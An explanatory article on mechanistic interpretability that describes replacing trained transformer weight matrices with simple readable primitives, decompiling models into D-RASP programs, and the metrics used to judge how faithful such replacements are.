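# Replacing the Weight Matrices of Trained Transformers with Simple, Readable Operations

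## What a transformer's matrices do, and what it means to replace them

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) and computes, at every position, a score for each token that might come next. Training adjusts several large matrices until these scores predict the next token well. The matrices store what the network has learned as decimal numbers, which a person can't interpret just by reading them.

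Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such a network computes. In one branch, researchers replace the learned matrices with operations short enough to state in words, such as "attend to the previous token" or "copy the same token", and then check whether the network still gives the same answers. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary program. By that analogy, replacing the matrices amounts to decompiling the weights into a short program.

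### One short input, step by step

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, b, o, r and t, and the input "b o r o". The network first looks up two vectors for each position, one from the token embedding matrix $E$, which has one column per vocabulary token, and one from the position embedding matrix $P$, which has one column per position. Each column is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model. The small models trained in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) have widths such as 16, 64 and 256, while large language models can reach tens of thousands. The vector at position 4 begins as the column for "o" plus the column for position 4. Position 2 also holds an "o", but its starting vector is different because it uses the column for position 2.

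This running vector is the residual stream. Every later component reads it by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its own result back in. The stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It has a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$, both of size $d_h \times d$, where $d_h$ is the head's own smaller width (often 64 or 128). Write $y_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $Qy_i$ and, for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, a key $Ky_j$. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

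$$a_{ij} = (Qy_i)^\top (Ky_j)$$

Standard implementations also divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, a constant that $Q$ can absorb. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If position 4 of "b o r o" gives positions 1 to 4 scores of 0, 0, 2 and 0, then position 3 receives a weight of about 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. The table of these weights for all pairs of positions is the head's attention pattern on that input.

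Two further matrices determine what the head moves. The value matrix $V$ ($d_h \times d$) maps each attended position to a value vector, and the head averages these vectors using the attention weights. The output matrix $O$ ($d \times d_h$) then maps the average back to $d$ numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position 4. In the example, most of what the head adds comes from the "r" at position 3.

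An MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the heads in each layer. It is a two-layer network with a nonlinear function in the middle. It works on each position separately and also adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, converts the stream into four scores, called logits. A network that has learned to continue repeated patterns should give "r" the highest logit here, because "r" followed the earlier "o".

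GPT-2-style models also normalize the stream before each read. Elhage and colleagues leave this layer normalization out of their algebra, reasoning that the neighbouring weights can absorb everything in it except a varying scale factor.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Regrouping the score formula gives $a_{ij} = y_i^\top (Q^\top K)\, y_j$, so the query and key matrices affect the head only through their product, the $d \times d$ QK matrix $Q^\top K$. The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of terms $(OV)\,y_j$, so $V$ and $O$ also matter only through their product, the $d \times d$ OV matrix. Models aren't run in this form because the products are far bigger than the factors, but the form is much better for analysis because it separates the head's two functions. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from there.

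Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model made only of attention heads, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the model's nonlinearity was in computing the attention patterns.

### Why the raw numbers cannot be read

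It is hard to tell what a trained model's QK matrix does from its entries, because the $d$ coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Let $R$ be any rotation of $d$-dimensional space. We can rotate the embeddings (replacing $E$ by $RE$ and $P$ by $RP$), apply the reverse rotation wherever a component reads from the stream ($Q$ becomes $QR^\top$, and likewise for $K$, $V$, $U$ and the MLP's input), and apply $R$ wherever a component writes to it. The rotations cancel, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but the QK matrix changes from $Q^\top K$ to $R\,Q^\top K R^\top$. In two dimensions, for example, a 45-degree rotation turns a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere into a matrix with 0.5 in all four cells.

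The argument can still hold when a model uses normalization. *QuaRot* (2024) points out that RMSNorm, a common variant, only divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. But full layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Separately trained models seem to represent much the same features, but rotated at random relative to each other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. A dictionary of features learned from one copy did worse than a constant guess on another. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it worked nearly as well as on its own model. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable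 from uniformly random ones.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that, contrary to the theory, individual coordinates in real models have some special significance. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. This finding shows that some coordinates are unusual, but it doesn't tell us what they represent.

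### The token basis

The two ends of the network do come with names. Each column of $E$ belongs to a known token, and so does each row of $U$. Multiplying the QK matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives

$$E^\top Q^\top K E,$$

a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The entry in row "o" and column "b" is the score that a position holding "o" gives to a position holding "b", as far as the tokens alone determine it. Apply the rotation from before and it cancels inside this product, so the table is the same for every rotated copy of the model. Using $P$ in place of $E$ gives a table over positions. For the OV matrix the corresponding product is $U\,OV\,E$, whose entries give the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. These are matrices in the token basis.

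Elhage and colleagues read such tables for models with one layer of attention and no MLPs, and found that the heads mostly copy. By their summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in one model tended to raise the logit of whatever token they attended to. They also found errors that the tables explain. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because the QK table links "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV table links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither table links all three words.

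This is harder in deeper layers, because a second-layer head reads the outputs of first-layer heads and MLPs as well as the embeddings, so $E$ alone no longer describes all of its input. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) assumed that the stream stays meaningful in vocabulary terms at every layer, and projected all the weights of GPT-2 medium into those terms. They found many readable groups of words, though they kept only the largest entries of each projection.

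The other difficulty is size. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token-basis table has about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry has a meaning, but there are too many for anyone to understand the table as a whole.

### Three simple matrices at work

A table of 2.5 billion entries is no trouble if it happens to be an identity matrix. This is the idea behind a primitive: a simple matrix or operation with a fixed meaning, taken from a library and used in place of learned weights. Huang and colleagues write two of theirs as "k == q" (the identity, where key equals query) and "k == q-1" (the identity shifted by one place). On the four-token vocabulary, in the order b, o, r, t, the two matrices are

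$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with rows for the query and columns for the key. Their effect depends on whether the rows and columns stand for tokens or for positions. At position 4 of "b o r o", where the current token is "o", a head with one of these matrices as its only source of scores does the following.

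| QK matrix | Rows and columns are tokens | Rows and columns are positions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Attends to copies of the current token: positions 2 and 4 | Attends to itself: position 4 |
| Shifted identity | Attends to the token one place earlier in the vocabulary, "b": position 1 | Attends to the previous position: position 3 |
| Zero | Attends equally to all four positions | Attends equally to all four positions |

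The matrix needs large entries for nearly all the attention to go to the matching positions. With ones on the diagonal, softmax gives each of the two matching "o"s a weight of 0.37 and each other position 0.13. Multiplying the matrix by ten raises the weight on each match to almost exactly 0.5.

Even a zero matrix can be useful. Used to compute attention scores, it gives every position equal attention, so the head returns each token's share of the input, such as a quarter "b", half "o" and a quarter "r". If an identity matrix passes these shares directly to the logits, the network outputs the most frequent token. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026), a plain-language account of the work with Huang, shows a program of this form extracted from a model trained to output the most frequent token.

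Two of the primitives in sequence can produce an induction head, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A first-layer head uses the shifted identity on positions to store at each position the token before it, so position 3 stores "o". A second-layer head then uses the identity to compare the current token with these stored tokens. At position 4, the current token "o" matches the one stored at position 3, so the head copies the token at that position, "r". Huang and colleagues recovered the same two steps from a transformer trained to copy strings without repeated tokens.

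### What exactly gets replaced

Replacing a weight matrix is the most demanding option. When an identity matrix replaces a learned QK matrix, it determines the head's scores on every input, including inputs longer than any the researchers tried, and the head computes a new attention pattern for each input.

Replacing the attention pattern itself is less demanding, because the substitute only has to produce the right table of weights for a given text, by any means, and the OV matrix can stay as trained. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's pattern from the text alone, then ran three pretrained models with such programs replacing a quarter of their heads. However, different rules can produce the same pattern on one input. If position 4 of "b o r o" attends to position 1, the rule might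 be "attend to the preceding letter of the vocabulary" or "attend to the first position". The input "r b t o" distinguishes the two, because position 4 would attend to position 2 under the vocabulary rule and still to position 1 under the other.

It is natural to replace an MLP as a whole, because its two matrices have a nonlinear step between them and do little that makes sense separately. Even a small MLP can be intricate. McCann ran 220,738 sample inputs through the first MLP of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and counted 67,313 different combinations of active neurons, each with its own linear formula. The overall function may still be simple to state. For example, one of Huang and colleagues' primitives puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 everywhere else, turning the shares (¼, ½, ¼, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0).

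### RASP and the aim of the work

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) supplies the vocabulary for such programs. It introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions. The operation `select` compares a list of keys with a list of queries and returns a table of true and false values, which corresponds to an attention pattern. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key less than query", the first row selects one position, the second row two and the third row all three. The operation `aggregate` then averages a list over the selected positions, so 10, 20, 30 becomes 10, 15, 20. Elementwise operations, which work on each position separately, correspond to the MLPs.

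Weiss and colleagues went from programs to networks. A person writes a RASP program, which indicates how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. *Tracr* (2023) automated the step from a RASP program to actual weights. Neither shows what a network trained in the ordinary way has learned. In theory, transformers can carry out RASP-like computations, and Huang and colleagues set out to test whether trained ones do, by translating them into a dialect called D-RASP and simplifying the result. Because a language model's training data is so varied, they do not expect the whole model to shrink to a short program, but they think it might contain short sub-programs for particular tasks.

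Engineers who compress models also replace weight matrices with simpler ones, so their work is easy to confuse with efforts to make the matrices readable. *ProcrustesGPT* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025) replaces the matrices of pretrained language models with "structured" ones, such as sums of Kronecker products (large matrices assembled from scaled copies of a small one), at compression rates between 14% and 36%. The researchers judge the result by parameter count and retained accuracy, not by whether anyone can read the factors. They also use the rotations that make raw weights unreadable, choosing for each layer the rotation under which its matrices compress best.

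Interpretability often makes the representation larger instead. In a model 768 wide with heads of width 64, one head's query and key matrices contain about 98,000 numbers, while the token-basis table made from them has billions. If that table is close to a scaled identity, writing it out saves no memory, but it lets a reader say what the head attends to.

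## How the quality of a replacement is measured

Suppose a researcher replaces a learned QK matrix that looks roughly like a scaled identity with an exact scaled identity. The researcher can judge the replacement by comparing the two matrices, the attention patterns they produce, the model's output probabilities or its final answers. These comparisons often give different results, because large differences at one stage of the computation can have little effect on later stages, and small ones can be amplified.

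### Weight error

The most direct method is to subtract one matrix from the other. The Frobenius error between a learned matrix $W$ and its replacement $\hat W$ is

$$\|W-\hat W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(W_{ij}-\hat W_{ij}\right)^2}$$

This needs no input text and takes almost no computation, but it gives every entry the same importance.

Take the zero matrix on the tokens b, o, r and t, and add 10 to all four entries in the row for the query "o". The Frobenius error is $\sqrt{4\times 100}=20$, yet the head still attends equally to every position, because a constant $c$ added to all of one query's scores cancels in the softmax:

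$$\frac{e^{a_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}+c}}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}$$

Subtracting each row's mean before comparing the matrices gets rid of harmless constants like this one.

A small weight error can also do a lot of damage. For example, with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a matrix with 10s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a Frobenius norm of about 316. Changing one diagonal entry to zero gives an error of 10, or about 3% of the norm. If that entry belongs to the word "the", the head fails on one of the most common words in English.

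Huang, Bakalova and colleagues use this kind of error to fit a replacement, but not to decide whether to keep it. When they try to replace an MLP with a primitive, they use an exact formula to find the matrix $C$ that minimizes $\|v-Cw\|_F^2$, where $v$ is the MLP's outputs and $w$ is the primitive's outputs. They keep the primitive only if the whole program still gives the same answers as the model.

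### Overlap between attention patterns

For attention patterns, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the real pattern and $\hat A$ the predicted one,

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose one row of the real pattern is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a program predicts (1, 0, 0). The minimums add up to 0.7 and the maximums to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.54, a harsh score given that the prediction matches 70% of the attention weight. Because the weights in every row sum to one, two patterns that share a fraction $m$ of their weight have an IoU of $m/(2-m)$. An IoU of 0.7 therefore means that the patterns share about 82% of their weight.

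The score can also be too high. A real row of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) against the same prediction gives 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. But many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token, where it has little effect (an attention sink). Suppose the first token's value vector is zero, and attending fully to the second token would add 10 to the right answer's logit. The real head adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to that logit, while the program adds nothing despite reproducing 90% of the attention.

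Short inputs inflate the score as well. In a model where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, position 1 must attend to itself, so every program gets the first row right. On a four-token input, "attend to the first token" and "attend to the previous token" also agree at position 2, which gives these two different rules an IoU of 0.33. With ten tokens, this falls to 0.11. An IoU should therefore be compared with the scores of simple guesses on the same text. Hayes and colleagues use three: each query attends only to a separately chosen random token, all queries attend only to the same random token, or attention is spread equally.

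Even so, IoU is a useful filter. Hayes and colleagues found that programs with a higher IoU generally did less damage when they replaced the real head, so they ran the more compute-intensive replacement test only on programs that scored well.

### Output probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the modified model's probabilities $q$:

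$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly, and its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. Researchers average it over positions and inputs or, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), measure it only at the final position.

KL divergence responds to changes in confidence, which may or may not change the answer. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the replacement gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

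$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.31$$

although both models prefer the same token. If the original gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the replacement reverses them, the divergence is only 0.0008, and the answer flips. KL has one big practical advantage, which is that it changes smoothly as the weights change. An optimizer can follow its slope downhill, whereas a count of changed answers moves in jumps.

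### Match accuracy

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the replacement and the original model choose the same top token at every scored position:

$$\text{match accuracy}=\frac{\text{inputs with the same answer at every scored position}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a program as faithful if its agreement with the model is at least 90%. In their formal-language tasks, the model outputs the set of tokens that may come next, and agreement requires the program to match the model on every token in the vocabulary at every position.

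A match accuracy of 90% is much harder to reach on a task with a long answer, such as copying, than on a task with a single scored position. Suppose a program agrees with the model at 99% of positions. If the task has one scored position, match accuracy is 99%. If it has 50 and the errors are independent, match accuracy is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, and the program would need to agree at about 99.8% of positions to reach 90%. In practice errors aren't independent, and match accuracy over 50 positions could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors share an input, to 99%, if they all fall on the same few inputs.

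Match accuracy doesn't measure confidence. If a replacement lowers the top token's probability from 99% to 51%, the output still counts as a match because the top token is the same. Match accuracy also counts agreement with the model's mistakes, so Huang, Bakalova and colleagues report task accuracy separately. If a model gets 95% of inputs right and a program matches it on 95%, the program's own accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

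### Perplexity and downstream tasks

For language models, where the text has no single correct continuation, the usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gives each actual next token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Since perplexity varies a lot between models and texts, Hayes and colleagues report the percentage increase over the unmodified model:

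$$\text{increase}=100\times\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{replaced}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}}$$

A rise from 10 to 11.6 is an increase of 16%.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so gains on some can cancel losses on others. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛ has a perplexity of 4, and so does a model that gives each of them ¼, so replacing the first with the second would leave perplexity unchanged. Perplexity also changes little when a model loses a skill it rarely needs. If one token in a thousand requires copying a name from earlier in the text, and a replacement cuts the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.09, the model has mostly lost the skill, but perplexity rises by only 0.23%.

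Downstream task accuracy, the share of benchmark questions that the modified model gets right, measures skills more directly. Hayes and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks with 200 questions each. At that size, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so small losses are hard to detect.

Accuracy also stops being informative once a model performs at chance. Hayes and colleagues put deliberately wrong programs into some of the heads of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and tested it on PIQA, a benchmark with two options per question. The model scored 48% with wrong programs in a quarter of its heads and 52% with them in half. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they don't show the effect of the extra damage.

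Accuracy can also hide damage when a model gets almost every answer right. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) tests GPT-2 small on a word-copying task that it gets right 99.5% of the time and on arithmetic that it never gets right. Accuracy can't fall any further on the arithmetic, and on the copying it can stay high even if the model becomes much less confident in the correct answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which still changes in both cases.

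### Putting the replacement into the running model

Weight error and IoU measure how closely a substitute resembles the original component in isolation, so someone has to guess which differences matter. Putting the substitute into the running model removes the guesswork, because every later layer receives the substitute's output, and any difference that affects those layers can reach the final answer. This is much stronger evidence than resemblance, but if the original component, such as an attention head, wasn't doing anything, even a perfect score is not evidence that the substitute is a good one.

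The obvious control for a replacement is to delete the component instead. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, Hayes and colleagues found that replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, however many heads were replaced. In TinyLlama, they found no distinguishable difference in perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were gone. They suspect that the easiest heads to imitate are largely attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect. Benchmark scores were even less sensitive, and were nearly the same for programs and deletion until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced.

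Deleting a head is easy to get wrong. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads and then mixes them with a single output matrix. Juli Huang found existing code that was meant to delete one head but zeroed a slice of the mixed output, which removes a bit of every head. The effects measured this way barely correlated (0.057) with those from correctly deleting each head, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Comparing a program against that kind of deletion would therefore use the wrong baseline.

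A random program tests whether any substitute of roughly the right form would work. Studies of circuits (subsets of a network's components that researchers think perform a task) use random controls in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Juli Huang compared five "important" attention heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads, using examples that had not been used to choose the important ones. Deleting the important heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 nats, compared with an average of 0.03 nats for the random draws.

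An explanation can beat a random control without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, deleting the circuit hurt performance more than deleting a random set of the same size and composition. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, deleting a different task's circuit hurt almost as much as deleting the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points.

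The equivalent control for programs is a wrong program, one written for a different kind of head. When Hayes and colleagues replaced 5–10% of the heads with programs drawn at random from other categories, perplexity rose by more than 1,000%. This was far worse than deletion, presumably because a wrong program feeds misleading information to later layers while a deleted head sends nothing. Deletion is therefore the harder baseline to beat. The wrong programs also weren't reliably wrong, because the categories failed the researchers' check that their average attention patterns were clearly different.

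### What goes in the gap

Deleting part of a network, or ablating it, means putting something else where its output used to be. Imagine a head that adds 6 to a certain logit on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half. There are several ways to fill the gap:

- **Zero ablation** adds 0, so it removes both the variation and the constant 5 that later layers may have come to rely on.
- **Mean ablation** adds 5, the average. This removes only the variation, although 5 is a value the head never actually produces.
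- **Resample ablation** adds the head's output on some other input, so either 4 or 6.
- **Optimal ablation** adds a learned constant, which an optimizer picks to do as little harm as possible.

The choice became a major concern after *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rechecked some well-known circuits. One of them completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had ablated the rest of GPT-2 small and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. Miller and colleagues varied the values that replaced the ablated activations, the token positions they ablated, and whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them. Some combinations gave scores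 above 100% and others below 0%.

The score even depended on whether the results were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

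Miller and colleagues also showed that which circuit is correct can depend on the value that replaces a removed connection. They used a small transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's so far. One of its connections carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zeroing, which removes it. Both results are correct, because resampling tests only whether the model needs the information that varies between inputs, while zeroing tests whether it needs any of the information the connection carries.

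More recent results are mixed on how much it matters what an ablated component's output is replaced with. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when another head fails. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with random noise, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking designed to account for backups scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four, so some of the sensitivity came from ablating heads one at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that several gradient-based methods for finding important components did well with values from another input and much less well with zeros. The choice of values also shifted the chance level of one of its scores from 0 to about 0.5.

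Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Their results may differ from those of Miller and colleagues because the choice of replacement values matters more when more of the original network is removed. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, whereas Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and removed nearly everything else.

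Passing one version of the test doesn't guarantee passing a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks its circuits with mean ablation and reports that they are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that resamples activations wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, including the most harmful one. A more modest remedy is to report results for the same components with several substitute values for the removed activations, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does.

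Scores also need a fixed zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common formula, in which $m$ is any performance measure averaged over inputs:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

The full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. The fully ablated model's performance depends on the values substituted for the ablated parts, so changing those values changes both the performance that scores 0 and the circuit's score.

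Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace what they remove with learned constants, the most lenient of these options, since the constants are optimized to do the least harm. They use the same vector at every position in the sequence, so it can't carry information about position. When they prune individual terms from the attention scores, they use zero, because replacing the key with a constant would add the same amount to all of a query's scores, and softmax would cancel it. The choice of constant is less of a concern here than in a circuit study, because the constants become part of the finished program and match accuracy tests the program with them included.

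### Fidelity against length

A program that reproduces every weight exactly will match the model perfectly, but nobody could read it. An empty program is easy to read and useless. To find something in between, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues minimize

$$D_{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned})+\lambda\times(\text{expected number of connections kept})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a connection. A high price gives a short, rough program and a low price a long, accurate one. Running the search at many prices gives a collection of programs like this invented one:

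| Program | Lines | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35% |
| B | 3 | 93% |
| C | 5 | 91% |
| D | 9 | 97% |
| E | 40 | 99% |

Program C can be discarded because B is shorter and more accurate. The other four form the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on length or accuracy without doing worse on the other. Plotting the frontier's match accuracy against length shows how much accuracy each extra line adds. Going from one line to three adds 58 percentage points, while going from nine to forty adds only two. If no short program matched a model well, its frontier would reach high accuracy only with long programs, or not at all.

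Huang, Bakalova and colleagues take the shortest program with at least 90% match accuracy, which would be B. They say they chose the 90% cut-off by common sense, and they checked whether a slightly different one would have produced a different algorithm. For each of 21 models, they compared all the pruning runs that scored above 90%. For 10 models, every run gave the same program. For 17, including those 10, every run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the chosen program.

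One exact translation shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, but line count doesn't measure how complex each line is. A line that uses "k == q" counts the same as a line with an arbitrary 150 × 150 matrix, even though the matrix contains 22,500 numbers that someone still has to explain.

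## Rewriting a transformer exactly as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues first turn the trained transformer into a program, which they can then shorten. They build the program directly from the weights, without search or training, and it gives exactly the same outputs as the network under one assumption about layer normalization. Heads in deeper layers read the outputs of earlier heads as well as the embeddings, so the program gives each earlier head's output its own variable, still expressed in terms of tokens or positions.

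### The D-RASP language

D-RASP has two kinds of variable. An activation variable $v$ holds one column of numbers for each position in the input. A selector $\alpha$ holds one attention score for each pair of positions. Every program starts with two activation variables, `token` and `pos`. The column of `token` at position $i$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the row for the token at that position and zeros elsewhere. The column of `pos` at position $i$ is also one-hot, with its 1 in row $i$. For "b o r o", with the vocabulary b, o, r, t, the third column of `token` is (0, 0, 1, 0).

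Four operations build everything else:

- `select` compares a query variable with a key variable through a matrix $A$, giving the scores $\alpha(i,j)=v_q(i)^\top A\,v_k(j)$. A key-only version uses a row vector $b$ instead, so that $\alpha(i,j)=b\,v_k(j)$ whatever the query is.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, applies softmax and averages a variable $w$ with the resulting weights:

$$v(i)=\sum_{j\le i}\frac{e^{\alpha_1(i,j)+\dots+\alpha_n(i,j)}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{\alpha_1(i,k)+\dots+\alpha_n(i,k)}}\;w(j)$$

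- `element_wise_op`, the per-position operation, computes $v(i)=f(v_1(i),\dots,v_s(i))$ for any function $f$.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get one logit per vocabulary token, $p(i)=A\,v(i)$.

The program adds up all its logits and applies softmax. If the task is to list every token that may come next, it applies a sigmoid to each logit instead.

Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP uses real-valued scores and softmax, as a transformer does. Because the scores add up before the softmax, two selectors can together express a rule that neither expresses alone, such as "attend to an earlier copy of this token". Suppose one selector gives a score of 3 to every copy of the current token, and another gives −3 to the current position. At the last position of "b o r o", the sums are 0, 3, 0 and 0, so the first "o" gets 87% of the attention.

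### Translating the first layer

Write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for the columns of `token` and `pos` at position $i$. The residual stream starts as $y_i=Et_i+Pp_i$. Substituting this into the formula for a head's attention scores and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

$$a_{ij}=t_i^\top E^\top Q^\top KE\,t_j+t_i^\top E^\top Q^\top KP\,p_j+p_i^\top P^\top Q^\top KE\,t_j+p_i^\top P^\top Q^\top KP\,p_j$$

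Each term has the form of a `select`, so the head becomes four selectors:

| Query | Key | Matrix | Example of one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | `token` | $E^\top Q^\top KE$ | Score that an "o" gives to a "b" |
| `token` | `pos` | $E^\top Q^\top KP$ | Score that an "o" gives to position 1 |
| `pos` | `token` | $P^\top Q^\top KE$ | Score that position 4 gives to a "b" |
| `pos` | `pos` | $P^\top Q^\top KP$ | Score that position 4 gives to position 3 |

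Their sum is the head's original score, so softmax returns the original attention weights. Call these weights $s_{ij}$, and write $W$ for the head's OV matrix. The head's output is then

$$W\sum_{j\le i}s_{ij}\,y_j=WE\sum_{j\le i}s_{ij}\,t_j+WP\sum_{j\le i}s_{ij}\,p_j$$

The two sums on the right are `aggregate` operations on `token` and `pos`. The transformer embeds the tokens and then averages them, whereas the program averages the one-hot vectors and postpones the multiplication by $WE$ until a later operation uses the result. Both orders give the same result because averaging combines different positions and the matrices combine different coordinates, but averaging first keeps the variables readable. For example, if the head attends only to the previous position, the first average at position 4 of "b o r o" is a one-hot vector with its 1 in the row for "r".

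This postponement isn't possible with an MLP, because a nonlinear function of a sum generally can't be split into separate functions of each term. The program therefore keeps the trained MLP as the function $f$ of a per-position operation, and the MLP's output stays in the $d$ raw coordinates of the residual stream.

### Paths through the deeper layers

After one layer with one head, the residual stream is a sum of five pieces: the token, the position, the head's average of the tokens, its average of the positions, and the MLP's output. A second-layer head can use any of the five as the query and any as the key, which makes 25 selectors.

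An induction head needs only one of the 25. Its query is the current token and its key is the first head's average of the tokens, so its matrix is

$$E^\top Q_2^\top K_2W_1E$$

where the subscripts number the layers. This is again a table over pairs of vocabulary tokens, and a scaled identity here gives the matching step of the induction head described earlier.

In general, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues name each variable by where its information started (the tokens, the positions or the output of some MLP) and the path of heads that have carried it since. Let $W_p$ be the product of the OV matrices along path $p$, with the latest layer on the left. Let $\mathcal T(x)$ be the matrix that takes a starting point into the residual stream: $E$ for tokens, $P$ for positions and the identity for an MLP's output. For a query variable $(x,p)$ and a key variable $(x',p')$, the selector matrix of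 a head is

$$A=\mathcal T(x)^\top\,W_p^\top\;Q^\top K\;W_{p'}\,\mathcal T(x')$$

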